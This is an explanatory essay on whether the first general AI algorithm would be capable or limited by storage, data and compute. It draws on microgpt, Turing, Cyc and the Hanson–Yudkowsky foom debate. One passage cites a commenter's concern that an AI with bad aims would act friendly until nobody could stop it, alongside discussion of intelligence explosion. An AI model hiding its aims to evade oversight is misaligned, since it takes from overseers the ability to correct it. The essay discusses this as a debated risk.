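# Would the first working general AI algorithm be highly capable, or limited by the storage and information its designers had?

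## What the question asks, and the argument for a limited first system

A general AI algorithm is a procedure, fixed in source code, that can learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task, given enough resources. Most writers call a system with that breadth artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The question is how capable the first system running such an algorithm would be. One view is that it would be modest, because high capability also requires memory, computing power and knowledge, and its designers would be short of them. The opposing view is that the algorithm is the hard part, and that enough hardware and recorded knowledge already exist to make the first system very capable almost at once.

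People who disagree about this may have different things in mind, because "the first AI" can mean source code, a trained system, or a system in wide use. Source code is the text that a programmer writes and a computer executes. A trained system is the source code plus everything it has learned from data. A system in wide use adds other parts to the trained system. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

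Months or years can pass between finishing the source code, training the system and releasing it to the public. The first AI will have learned nothing when its source code is finished, so it will be weak at that point under any theory. The main training run of a leading model then takes weeks or months, followed by more training, testing and integration. By the time the public can use "the first AI", it may be several versions past the first one that worked. The dispute is about the trained system in the period just after the algorithm starts to work.

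### One learning program, three sizes of system

The whole process of learning fits in a short program. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses 200 lines of Python to train and run a tiny language model of the same basic kind as the one behind ChatGPT.

The program invents first names. It starts with a list of 32,033 real names and a mathematical function that takes the letters of a name so far and returns a probability for each of 27 possible next symbols (26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name). The function contains 4,192 adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. At each training step, the program takes a name from the list, looks up the probability the function gave to each correct next letter, and scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to find whether slightly increasing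 each parameter would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Random guessing among 27 symbols gives an error of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the error falls to about 2.37, so the probability given to the right letter typically rises from less than 4 per cent to 9 per cent. To run the trained system, which engineers call inference, the program freezes the parameters and draws letters one after another. It produces fairly plausible names, such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

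That minute of training used storage, information and compute, the resources in dispute. Storage is the memory in which a system keeps what it has learned and what it is working on. At two bytes per number, the parameters of microgpt fill about eight kilobytes of it. Information is the text, recordings, experience and experimental results from which a system can learn, which here is the list of names. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations available to train or run a system, though people also use the word for the chips themselves. A team can have a great deal of information that its system has never learned from because it lacked the compute. Each training step reads one name, so the finished system has seen 1,000 names and never read the other 31,033. Reading the whole list once would have taken about half an hour.

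The illustrative figures below show the same procedure with more storage and text. They assume two bytes per parameter, 600 kilobytes of text per book, and four characters per token (the unit of text a language model reads). They also use the usual rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. The AI chip in the last column sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

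| Storage and information | Parameters | Tokens of text | Training operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A megabyte and a shelf of 30 books | 500 thousand | 4.5 million | about 10 trillion | a few minutes at most on a laptop |
| Ten gigabytes and a library of 100,000 books | 5 billion | 15 billion | about 5 × 10²⁰ | two weeks on one AI chip |
| A data centre (one terabyte of parameters) and the internet | 500 billion | 15 trillion | about 5 × 10²⁵ | seven or eight weeks on 25,000 AI chips |

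The system trained on the bookshelf writes mostly real words in an order that seldom makes sense. The one trained on the library writes fluent paragraphs, but its facts are unreliable. It has 5 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The data-centre run produces the base model for a present-day chatbot, which its developer then trains further on sample conversations and scored answers. From the top of the table to the bottom, storage grows a millionfold and compute about three-trillionfold, while the learning procedure stays the same.

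Karpathy describes everything beyond microgpt's 200 lines as "just efficiency", and mathematically he is right, because none of the changes between microgpt and a production model alters the core algorithm. But microgpt handles one number at a time, at roughly three million operations a second, and at that rate the data-centre run would take about 500 billion years. So it matters a good deal whether efficiency counts as part of the algorithm, because a first version that learned correctly but a million times too slowly would be limited on any hardware its designers could find.

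The example also shows the difference between the size of the source code and the size of the learned model, which are easy to confuse. In microgpt they are about equal, since 200 lines come to perhaps ten kilobytes. Raising the number of layers (the repeated blocks of the function) from 1 to 100 adds two characters to the source code and 304,128 parameters to the model. In the data-centre run, the learned model is about a hundred million times the size of those 200 lines. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of working notes by Issa Rice, uses this distinction to clarify older arguments about whether intelligence has a simple theory. The top level, the code that somebody writes, can be very simple even if what it learns is large and messy, so the messiness of minds does not rule out a short algorithm.

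Both sizes are less definite than they look. Most AI programs call on large libraries of other people's code, and whether to count those is debatable, though microgpt needs only Python itself. Engineers can often compress a trained model with little loss, so its size on disk is an upper bound on what it has learned. The length of a program is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find, since decades of research went into microgpt's 200 lines.

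### "Working", "first" and "highly capable"

A learning program can work in the sense that microgpt does, meaning that it runs, its error falls, and more resources would improve it. If a team announces a general algorithm based on small trials like that, the first working system is weak almost by definition. But "working" can also mean that a trained system already handles nearly any intellectual task at a respectable level. In that case, its designers have already supplied the storage and information needed for that level, and the only remaining question is how far the system is from the highest level of capability.

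In a 2014 exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong, participants mostly agreed about what would happen but disagreed about which system to count as the first. *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, the essay under discussion, argued that the first human-level AIs would probably not undergo an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. One commenter called part of it "borderline tautological", since a chimpanzee-level system would surely come before a superhuman one. The essay's author expected human-level thought to arrive first at a hundredth of human speed. Another commenter replied that such a system would not be human-level, because nobody could hold a conversation with it.

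"First" is ambiguous too. It may mean the first general system in the present line of language models, or the first of a kind that nobody has discovered yet. In the present line, the designers are companies that already own data centres and have collected most of the public internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Such companies have plenty of storage, though their storage and information may still fall short of what high capability requires. If we instead date the present line from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the first system was a 2017 translation program, which was certainly limited. An algorithm of an undiscovered kind could come from a handful of people with a few machines, as in a scenario that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked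 out. They might start with very little storage and information but be able to get much more.

As for "highly capable", the bar here is a system better than the best human experts at most intellectual work. Other authors set theirs lower or higher:

- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the breadth and proficiency of one well-educated adult, and explicitly leave out the pooled knowledge of all such adults.
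- AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a milestone for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a separate one for superintelligence, where the gap between the system and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.
- Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

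The case for a limited first system gets stronger further down that list. A well-educated adult has one brain and a few decades of experience, so that much storage and information must be enough for some learner to meet the first standard. No one has ever been an expert in most fields, and a large organisation draws on the training of thousands of people. A first system could therefore meet the adult standard and fall far short of the other two.

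Capability does not rise evenly either. Hendrycks and colleagues split general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each, and by their scoring GPT-4 reached 27 per cent of the adult standard and GPT-5 reached 57. Both models scored zero on one of the ten, long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. They had plenty of disk space and memory chips, but they could not add to their learned knowledge once training had ended. A system like that stays at the level its designers could pay for until they train it again, whereas one that keeps learning could start weak and improve in use. By 2026 AI had become extremely strong in some areas, and Genewein and colleagues list among its recent results a proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Superhuman results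 in some fields do not settle whether a system meets a standard that covers most intellectual work.

### The five premises

With the terms in place, the argument for a limited first system goes like this:

1. Capability depends on stored knowledge as well as on the algorithm.
2. High capability needs much storage.
3. High capability needs much information.
4. The first designers would not have that much storage and information at hand.
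5. They could not get it quickly.

Therefore the first system would be limited, and would stay limited for some time.

The table above illustrates premise 1 for one algorithm, but the premise could be false of others. A good enough reasoner could conceivably work out what it needs from very little information. The knowledge in its memory would then be a by-product of its capability and hardly a condition for it.

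The premises about storage and information depend on how much counts as "much". Let $S^*$ and $I^*$ be the least storage and information the algorithm needs to produce a highly capable system, and let $S_0$ and $I_0$ be what the designers have on the first day. The system starts out limited if $S_0 < S^*$ or if $I_0 < I^*$. The "or" favours the argument, because an opponent has to show that the designers have enough of both resources. However, $S^*$ and $I^*$ depend on the algorithm. A learner with high sample efficiency, meaning that it needs little data to reach a given level of skill, has a small $I^*$. The two also trade off against each other to some extent, because a larger model can often manage with less data. Nobody can measure either number for an algorithm that nobody has found, so estimates have to rely on the two kinds of learner that exist, brains and current models.

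The argument says that high capability needs much storage and that a small team would lack it, which works only if "much" means the same amount both times. The first premise is easy to establish by human standards, where "much" might mean more than fits in a notebook, and the second is easy to establish by the standards of a large company. But a terabyte disk is cheap and holds an enormous amount of text, so a small team could have much storage by the first standard and still lack it by the second.

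Compute has no premise of its own. It enters the argument through both storage and information, because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A team with enough storage and a full copy of the internet could still be limited by a lack of chips, just as microgpt's training run used only a minority of the names in its dataset. Premises 4 and 5 make most sense if they are read as covering compute too.

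If premise 5 alone is false, the designers lack something the system needs at first but can get it quickly. The first system is then still limited, but only briefly, and both sides can claim to have been right. How long the limit lasts depends on what was missing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, with a lot of uncertainty in every factor. At that rate, a team with a thousandth of the effective compute it needs would take three years to get enough. But that is the growth rate of a whole field, and a single team can sometimes grow much faster. It can go from one chip to 25,000 by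 signing a contract, if the chips exist and somebody will rent them out. It can't get information that nobody has recorded yet, such as the results of experiments still to be run, in the same way.

A short period in which AI systems are still limited could help a lot or very little. One commenter on the 2014 essay thought that many of the dangers of AI would be easy to deal with if people could see how the systems behave while they are still too dumb to do much harm. Another objected that a system with bad aims would act friendly until nobody could stop it. The reply was that a system as smart as a chimpanzee could not plan that far ahead. That seems right, but it only helps if the system stays at that level long enough for somebody to study it.

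### Where the argument comes from

No single author seems to have put forward all five premises. They come from different sources and are not always easy to reconcile.

The 2014 essay makes the hardware part of the argument directly. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections, and one of the largest computers of the day took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. An AI on that basis would think 2,400 times slower than a person. The essay adds that an AI with access to its own source code would not necessarily be able to improve it, and that ideas for improvement get harder to find as the easy ones run out. It does not discuss a shortage of information. The replies mostly disputed the hardware claim. One commenter wrote that simulating a brain neuron by neuron should take far more computation than running whatever algorithm the brain runs, just as simulating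 a chip at the level of its silicon takes more than running the program. The author fairly answered that nobody knew what the brain's algorithms were, so $S^*$ remains unknown.

The part about knowledge has a different origin, in the economist Robin Hanson's long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The opposing view is older than either, and goes back to the proposal for the field's founding workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that the computers of their day might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the higher functions of the brain, but held that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Nathaniel Rochester, who co-wrote the proposal, shared responsibility for the design of the IBM 701, whose basic memory held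 2,048 words of 36 bits, or about nine kilobytes. The parameters of microgpt would nearly fill it. Training would not fit, since the program keeps four numbers for every parameter (its value, the latest correction and two running averages). For the method that eventually succeeded, machine capacity was a far bigger obstacle in 1955 than McCarthy and colleagues allowed. A defender of the proposal can still argue that some better algorithm, which nobody has yet found, would have managed with less.

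According to Issawiki, Hanson holds that the right architecture and a lot of raw data are not enough, because a system also needs considerable content to make sense of the data. Rice comments that the key question is how much content, in bytes, a system has to start with. Both sides have mostly argued without estimating that amount.

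## Whether capability comes from the algorithm or from accumulated knowledge

In 1950, long before that debate, the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote that he would be surprised if it needed more than 10⁹ binary digits to play well, at least against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, about half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

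Turing then asked how anyone would fill that much storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish the job if they discarded nothing. That assumes they work every day of the year (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). At 250 working days a year, it would take eighty people. Either way, the job would take thousands of person-years, and Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

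Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so programmers might have to write only a small part of the mind. They would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another, much as evolution does but faster. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's.

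He also saw that a learner can lack information even with a teacher. If the teacher gives only rewards and punishments, the pupil receives at most one digit of information per signal. At one signal a second, conveying 10⁹ digits would take nearly 32 years, so the teacher would need a richer channel, such as language.

Turing's proposal therefore partly supports both views. The algorithm is short, but the machine starts out ignorant and becomes capable only after a long education. He left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or should have a complete system of logic built in, with definitions and propositions taking up most of its storage. The largest attempt at the second design began in 1984.

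### Lenat's diagnosis and the Cyc project

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, turned to hand-written knowledge because his learning programs kept stalling. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), then ran out of worthwhile things to try. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too.

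Lenat (1989) argued in *When Will Machines Learn?* that people learn at the fringe of what they already know, so a program that knows very little learns very slowly. The largest learning programs of the time knew perhaps ten thousand things, a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He saw two ways to close the gap. One was to work out everything that nature builds into a newborn, put it in a machine with a body, and raise the machine for years, which is more or less Turing's child machine. The other was to write down the tens of millions of things that everybody knows, after which the machine could learn the rest by reading.

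*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives a fairly concrete reason why learning should speed up as a system's knowledge grows. The easiest way to add a new fact is to copy a similar one and edit it, and a larger collection is more likely to contain something similar. For example, if the system contains a rule about using infiltrators in war and the fact that doctors often treat disease as an invader, it could propose a medical version of the rule by itself.

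Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff read ordinary sentences and looked for what the writer had left out. For example, when a sentence says that somebody led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. A staff member would write that fact in formal logic, generalise it as far as possible while keeping it usually true, and check it against everything already in the system. A reasoning program then chained such facts together. Cyc could use rules such as "people love their children" to work out that someone watching their daughter take her first step is probably smiling.

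Lenat's forecasts are specific enough to check. In 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994, when it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own from online text. In answer to the question in his title, when machines would learn, he gave a tongue-in-cheek date of September 1, 1994. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million hand-written axioms after a hundred person-years of work, and still expected learning from text to take off soon. He also argued that the exact count was misleading, since one general rule can replace a million specific ones. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for use. By 2023 it held tens of millions of hand-written assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years and around $200 million.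 Cyc's owner found paying customers, mostly for fairly standard database and search work, but Cyc never reached the point where it would start teaching itself.

This is unusually good evidence, because Lenat came close to carrying out the plan that Turing had dismissed. His project took 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of Turing's figure. Cyc could not play the imitation game, although it held slightly more information than Turing thought the game needed. Its 30 million assertions come to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, since an assertion that links three terms from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 50 bits.

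The failure of Cyc is strong evidence against one part of Lenat's diagnosis, that hand-written facts will set off self-sustaining learning. It is much weaker evidence against the other part, that a system that knows more learns faster, because Cyc never had a good general method of learning to speed up. Cyc also lacked a good general method of reasoning. In a footnote, Lenat admits that its all-purpose theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that his team quietly switched it off around 2013. Cyc relied instead on about 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each of which handled one kind of problem.

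### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

Cyc was still under way when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it. Their debate ran as blog posts through the second half of 2008 and ended with a live event at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange. They mainly debated whether a single AI project could go from tiny to dominant in a few weeks. Much of that debate was about how far capability depends on architecture, meaning the general design of a mind, and how far on content, meaning the particular things it knows and can do.

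Hanson described what he took to be the crux in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary on his blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose that many powerful insights into thinking remain undiscovered, that a mind has to be restructured to use each of them, and that one team builds an AI around one of them. The AI might then find the next insight before anybody else, rebuild itself, and eventually become so good at learning that it could go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world combined within weeks. Even this AI needs the knowledge, so both men could accept premise 1, that capability depends on stored knowledge as well as on the algorithm. They disagreed about how quickly a good enough algorithm could acquire that knowledge, which has more to do with premise 5.

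Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was that chimps share about 95 per cent of our DNA and have broadly similar brains, yet nobody can explain to a chimp that Paris is the capital of France. He also pointed to science, a single invention that allowed progress in many unrelated fields. If one idea about how to think could do that, there may be others. He thought that people underrate the algorithms in their own heads and give their knowledge all the credit, because they can observe what they know but not the machinery that uses it. When programmers type in the knowledge without the machinery, he wrote, they get "only a tape recorder playing back human words". He estimated that about ten big insights were still missing, and possibly only one or two.

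Hanson answered the chimp comparison by arguing that humans stand apart because they can pass on and accumulate discoveries. Culture gives very little benefit until a species has enough language and enough use for it, and a great deal after that, so a small difference between brains could produce an enormous difference in power. Science similarly needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change in their brains. He added that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He compared minds to cities, which work mostly because of a vast number of details,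 so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce an instant rival to New York.

The threshold argument seems to me the best thing on Hanson's side, but it is less reassuring than he made it sound.

If a small change in design can take a learner over the threshold, an AI developer could build a system that crosses it too. The first such AI would already have a written culture to learn from, whereas the first humans to cross the threshold had to build one up over thousands of generations.

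### Typed-in knowledge and learned knowledge

"Content" can mean facts that people type in, as with Cyc, or whatever a program has learned for itself, and this difference turned out to matter more than either man's main thesis. Hanson's case for Cyc treated the two as nearly interchangeable. In his 2008 defence of Lenat on Overcoming Bias, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own format. A commenter there quotes him as saying that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writing. Instead, language models learn from random human writing, and their developers never needed Cyc.

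Language models also cast doubt on Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, he argued, but Cyc would turn out to know nothing about the real world. Hanson replied that if someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a new random symbol, you couldn't hold a conversation either. Language models start from such symbols. In microgpt, each letter is a number from 0 to 25, and if Karpathy had shuffled those numbers consistently before training, the program would have learned to produce equally good names. A language model learns in enormous detail how its symbols go together, and that is enough for it to answer questions about Paris. So meaningless labels were probably not Cyc's weakness. A likelier problem is that it had far too few connections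 between them and no good way of finding more.

The city comparison is much weaker once we consider learned content. Hanson was right that a capable mind is a mass of detail, but that doesn't mean people have to engineer it, since a program like microgpt can learn it from data. Yudkowsky was right that a short program might be enough, though it would still need the detail. *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI* quotes the AI researcher Rich Sutton's conclusion from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". This doesn't fit either man's 2008 position very well, because the general method is closer to Yudkowsky's view while the reliance on computation is closer to Hanson's.

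### The human genome as a test case

The human genome is the one specification of a general learner that we can measure. It has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes roughly 775 megabytes.

The genome is far too small to describe an adult brain connection by connection. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. If the genome only listed which neuron each connection leads to, it would run out of space after about 170 million connections, and the brain has trillions. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain and for letting it learn, along with a rough layout and some instincts. On Yudkowsky's figure of 95 per cent shared DNA, the difference between us and chimpanzees fits into about 40 megabytes, and much of that presumably has nothing to do with the brain.

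Most of the genome has no known function or concerns things other than the brain, so 775 megabytes is an overestimate. But DNA does nothing outside a living cell, so the cell's machinery is also part of the specification. Even a short specification can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one.

The genome is decent evidence that a general learning algorithm can be small, and equally good evidence that the algorithm is not enough for high capability. A newborn can't talk and takes about two decades to become a competent adult, and what that adult can do depends on what other people already know. People living 50,000 years ago had nearly the same genome as we do, but they had no writing, no mathematics beyond perhaps some counting, and no medicine that a modern doctor would recognise. By the standard of today's experts, the first general learners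 on Earth were limited, and they stayed limited for a very long time because the information did not exist yet. In the 2011 debate, Hanson imagined a group of humans with somewhat better brains living in a forest, cut off from everybody else. He expected the rest of us to outcompete them easily because we have the larger stock of accumulated knowledge.

We can also keep the knowledge fixed and change the algorithm. A chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns to read, even though it is surrounded by books and people willing to teach it. Better information does little for a learner that can't absorb it. Together, the two comparisons suggest that algorithm and knowledge combine more like a product than a sum. Plenty of one can't make up for almost none of the other, whether the missing part is the learner, as in Cyc, or the facts, as with Hanson's improved humans.

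Two differences weaken the analogy between an AI and a first generation of humans. The AI's designers can give it a written culture from the start. It also has to be trained only once, because a trained system can be copied in minutes, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

### How the two men's predictions turned out

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong went through the 700-odd pages of the debate looking for predictions that had since come due. The rule for scoring them was to ask whose view would have left a believer more surprised by the following fifteen years. These are the verdicts that bear on architecture and content:

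| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| What drives progress in AI? | Mostly cheaper hardware and accumulated content | Mostly better algorithms, and a 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | Hanson |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design skip most human knowledge? | No | Largely, yes | Unclear |
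| How many insights are missing? | A great many small ones | About ten, or fewer | Depends on the reading |

Overall, the reviewer scored Hanson slightly ahead, or level if Cyc is given a lot of weight. Many people who replied disagreed, and some of their objections are more informative than the score.

Nobody disputed that Yudkowsky had won on Cyc, but one commenter argued that Hanson's mistake about it also undermined his other answers. Anyone who admires Cyc, the commenter reasoned, must think that intelligence takes a lot of custom engineering for each skill, and so should have predicted that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) couldn't work at all. This is a fair reading of Hanson's 2008 posts, but it is harder to reconcile with his 2011 summary, where he lists "mass data beating elegant theories" among the recent successes of AI and suggests that Lenat may have sought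 the wrong content or format.

In the argument about compute, one commenter imagined sending a shipment of modern AI chips back to 2008, and thought researchers would have invented today's methods only a little faster. The commenter thought that sending back the papers without the chips would have got them "pretty far, pretty quickly". The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, ran at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, it could have trained the library-sized model from the earlier table in about six days, but the data-centre model would have taken about 1,600 years. So the commenter is right that the papers would have helped a great deal. Hanson is also right that hardware would then have stopped progress well short of a modern system, so a lab that received today's algorithm in 2008 would have had a limited first system.

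Yudkowsky replies that researchers have needed so much compute only because they aren't clever enough to manage with less. No evidence so far rules that out, but the past fifteen years give no particular reason to believe it. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by separating training from use. A laptop can run a respectable language model, so perhaps thinking takes little compute and only finding the right parameters takes a lot. The reviewer answered that the models that fitted on a laptop were much worse than the large ones, and that a mind without enough compute to learn is missing a big part of intelligence. The point about learning is the important one for the first system, since its designers have to supply the compute for training before the system can think with little.

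The reviewer called the question of human knowledge unclear because the evidence pointed both ways. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since his view had always allowed that narrow tools could work without much knowledge. GPT-4, by contrast, learned from a large share of everything people have written. One commenter thought this question should have gone to Hanson, because the systems closest to being useful relied so heavily on imitating human experts. That seems right for 2023, since few fields have the exact rules and unambiguous winner that let a program learn Go by playing against itself.

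The reviewer and commenters agreed even less about the number of insights. The reviewer relied on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the main difference was much more compute, and that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of hacks that people later remove. Karpathy's 200-line program supports the commenter on the core algorithm, but it would need 500 billion years for the full training run, which suggests that the little improvements matter too. Another commenter concluded more harshly that if people still argue about how a prediction came out after the results are in, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. That criticism fits the last row of the table fairly well but hardly applies to the first.

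Hanson has since changed his view a little. In *Foom Update*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that recent systems use relatively simple architectures with very large datasets and parameter counts, and he grants that they suggest "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance". He doesn't think this influence is obviously larger than in earlier AI. He adds that the best systems are not much better than the second and third best, which counts against the idea that one secret insight will decide everything.

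### What language models settle

Language models have all but settled that an AI doesn't need hand-written knowledge. A model starts from random numbers and learns from text the sort of common sense that Lenat's staff spent decades writing down. Lenat and Marcus still argued in 2023 that language models knew and reasoned too little to be trustworthy, and that they should be combined with a system like Cyc. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Later models largely avoid such mistakes without using Cyc. A separate and stronger argument for Cyc is that it can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from.

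Lenat seems to have been right that knowing more makes learning faster, though he was wrong that people would first have to enter the knowledge by hand. A trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and an untrained copy of the same program can't do this at all.

For this family of algorithms, then, premise 1 is true. The same code that produces a capable chatbot from the internet produces near-nonsense from thirty books. We can't tell from these models how much of the text a better algorithm would need, because their parameters mix facts with ways of reasoning, and nobody has cleanly removed the facts to see how much reasoning is left. The reasoning may be the valuable part, and today's methods may need far more text to learn it than a better algorithm would. The genome is some evidence for this, since human children become general reasoners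 without reading anything like the whole internet. But it doesn't support the stronger idea that a learner could do without accumulated knowledge altogether, because no human has ever managed that.

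## How much storage a highly capable system needs

Premise 2 is that a highly capable system needs a lot of storage. Whether this would hold back the first designers depends on the amount. A phone can hold a few gigabytes, but only a large organisation can afford thousands of terabytes of fast memory.

A system needs long-term storage for what it has learned and working memory for what it is dealing with at the moment. Reading speed matters too, because a computer running a language model of the simplest design has to read every parameter to produce each token. The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, reads about a terabyte a second from its memory, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of parameters 100 times a second. The one-terabyte data-centre model described earlier wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if it did, it would produce only about one token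 a second.

Human working memory is much smaller. *One Minute Every Moment* estimates it at about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, based on the memory athlete Andrea Muzii, who memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. That is less information than a minute of speech contains. The true figure may well be smaller, because five minutes is long enough to move digits into long-term memory.

A language model's working memory takes up much more space than the text it has read. The model keeps intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a fairly typical large design, with 80 layers and 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, these results take about 330 kilobytes per token. A book of 150,000 tokens therefore takes up about 49 gigabytes of working memory, although its text takes up only 600 kilobytes on disk.

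A system's capacity is also different from the amount of useful information it holds. In a 2024 addition to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gives the example of a model with 100 billion random parameters, trained on a single token. The model has enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. Many disagreements about the size of human memory come from comparing one person's estimate of capacity with another's estimate of information.

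### Counting synapses

The brain probably stores most of what it learns in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. So one way to estimate its capacity is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many bits a synapse can store. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a piece of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and looked for places where one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses have had the same history of signals, so if the brain set their strength exactly, they would be the same size. Any difference in size shows how imprecise the setting is, and therefore how many sizes can be told apart. Four distinguishable sizes would give two bits, and sixteen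 would give four. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine (the small bump that carries a synapse), compared with 2.7 to 4.7 in earlier measurements.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by five bits each and get roughly 50 terabytes. The spine measurements imply 1 to 1.5 trillion bits per cubic centimetre of cortex, so a human cortex of around 500 cubic centimetres would hold a similar amount, 60 to 90 terabytes.

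Zheng and Meister call their own figure a vast overestimate of what the brain stores, and they are surely right. It assumes that every synapse varies independently, but the brain stores a lot of the same information more than once. Byrnes points out that the visual cortex consists of many small patches that each process a bit of the visual field, and each patch has to learn separately how to detect edges. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Synapses also take part in calculations as well as storing information, so the brain may need 1,000 synapses for a fact it uses in 1,000 different calculations.

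### Measuring what people remember

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured human memory directly, without analyzing the brain's hardware. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analyzed his own and other people's experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. After minutes or days they took true/false or multiple-choice tests, which can detect even a vague memory. Landauer often subtracted the score of a group that had never seen the material, to allow for intelligent guessing, and then divided the information remembered by the time spent studying.

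Landauer estimated that people store about two bits a second in long-term memory, whatever the kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that adds up to about 370 megabytes. Landauer's own estimate of the total was on the order of 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which matches Turing's guess at the storage a computer would need to play the imitation game well.

The conversion from test scores to bits may understate how much people store. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains that Landauer's model assumes the viewer stores a random code for each picture and makes a mistake only when two pictures share a code. The error rate then shows how long the codes must be. Adults who chose the right picture 93 per cent of the time would need at least 13.8 bits per picture. Viewers with the same score get the same estimate, even if one could have drawn the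 pictures from memory and another only found them familiar. Merkle adds that the experiments leave out skills such as riding a bicycle.

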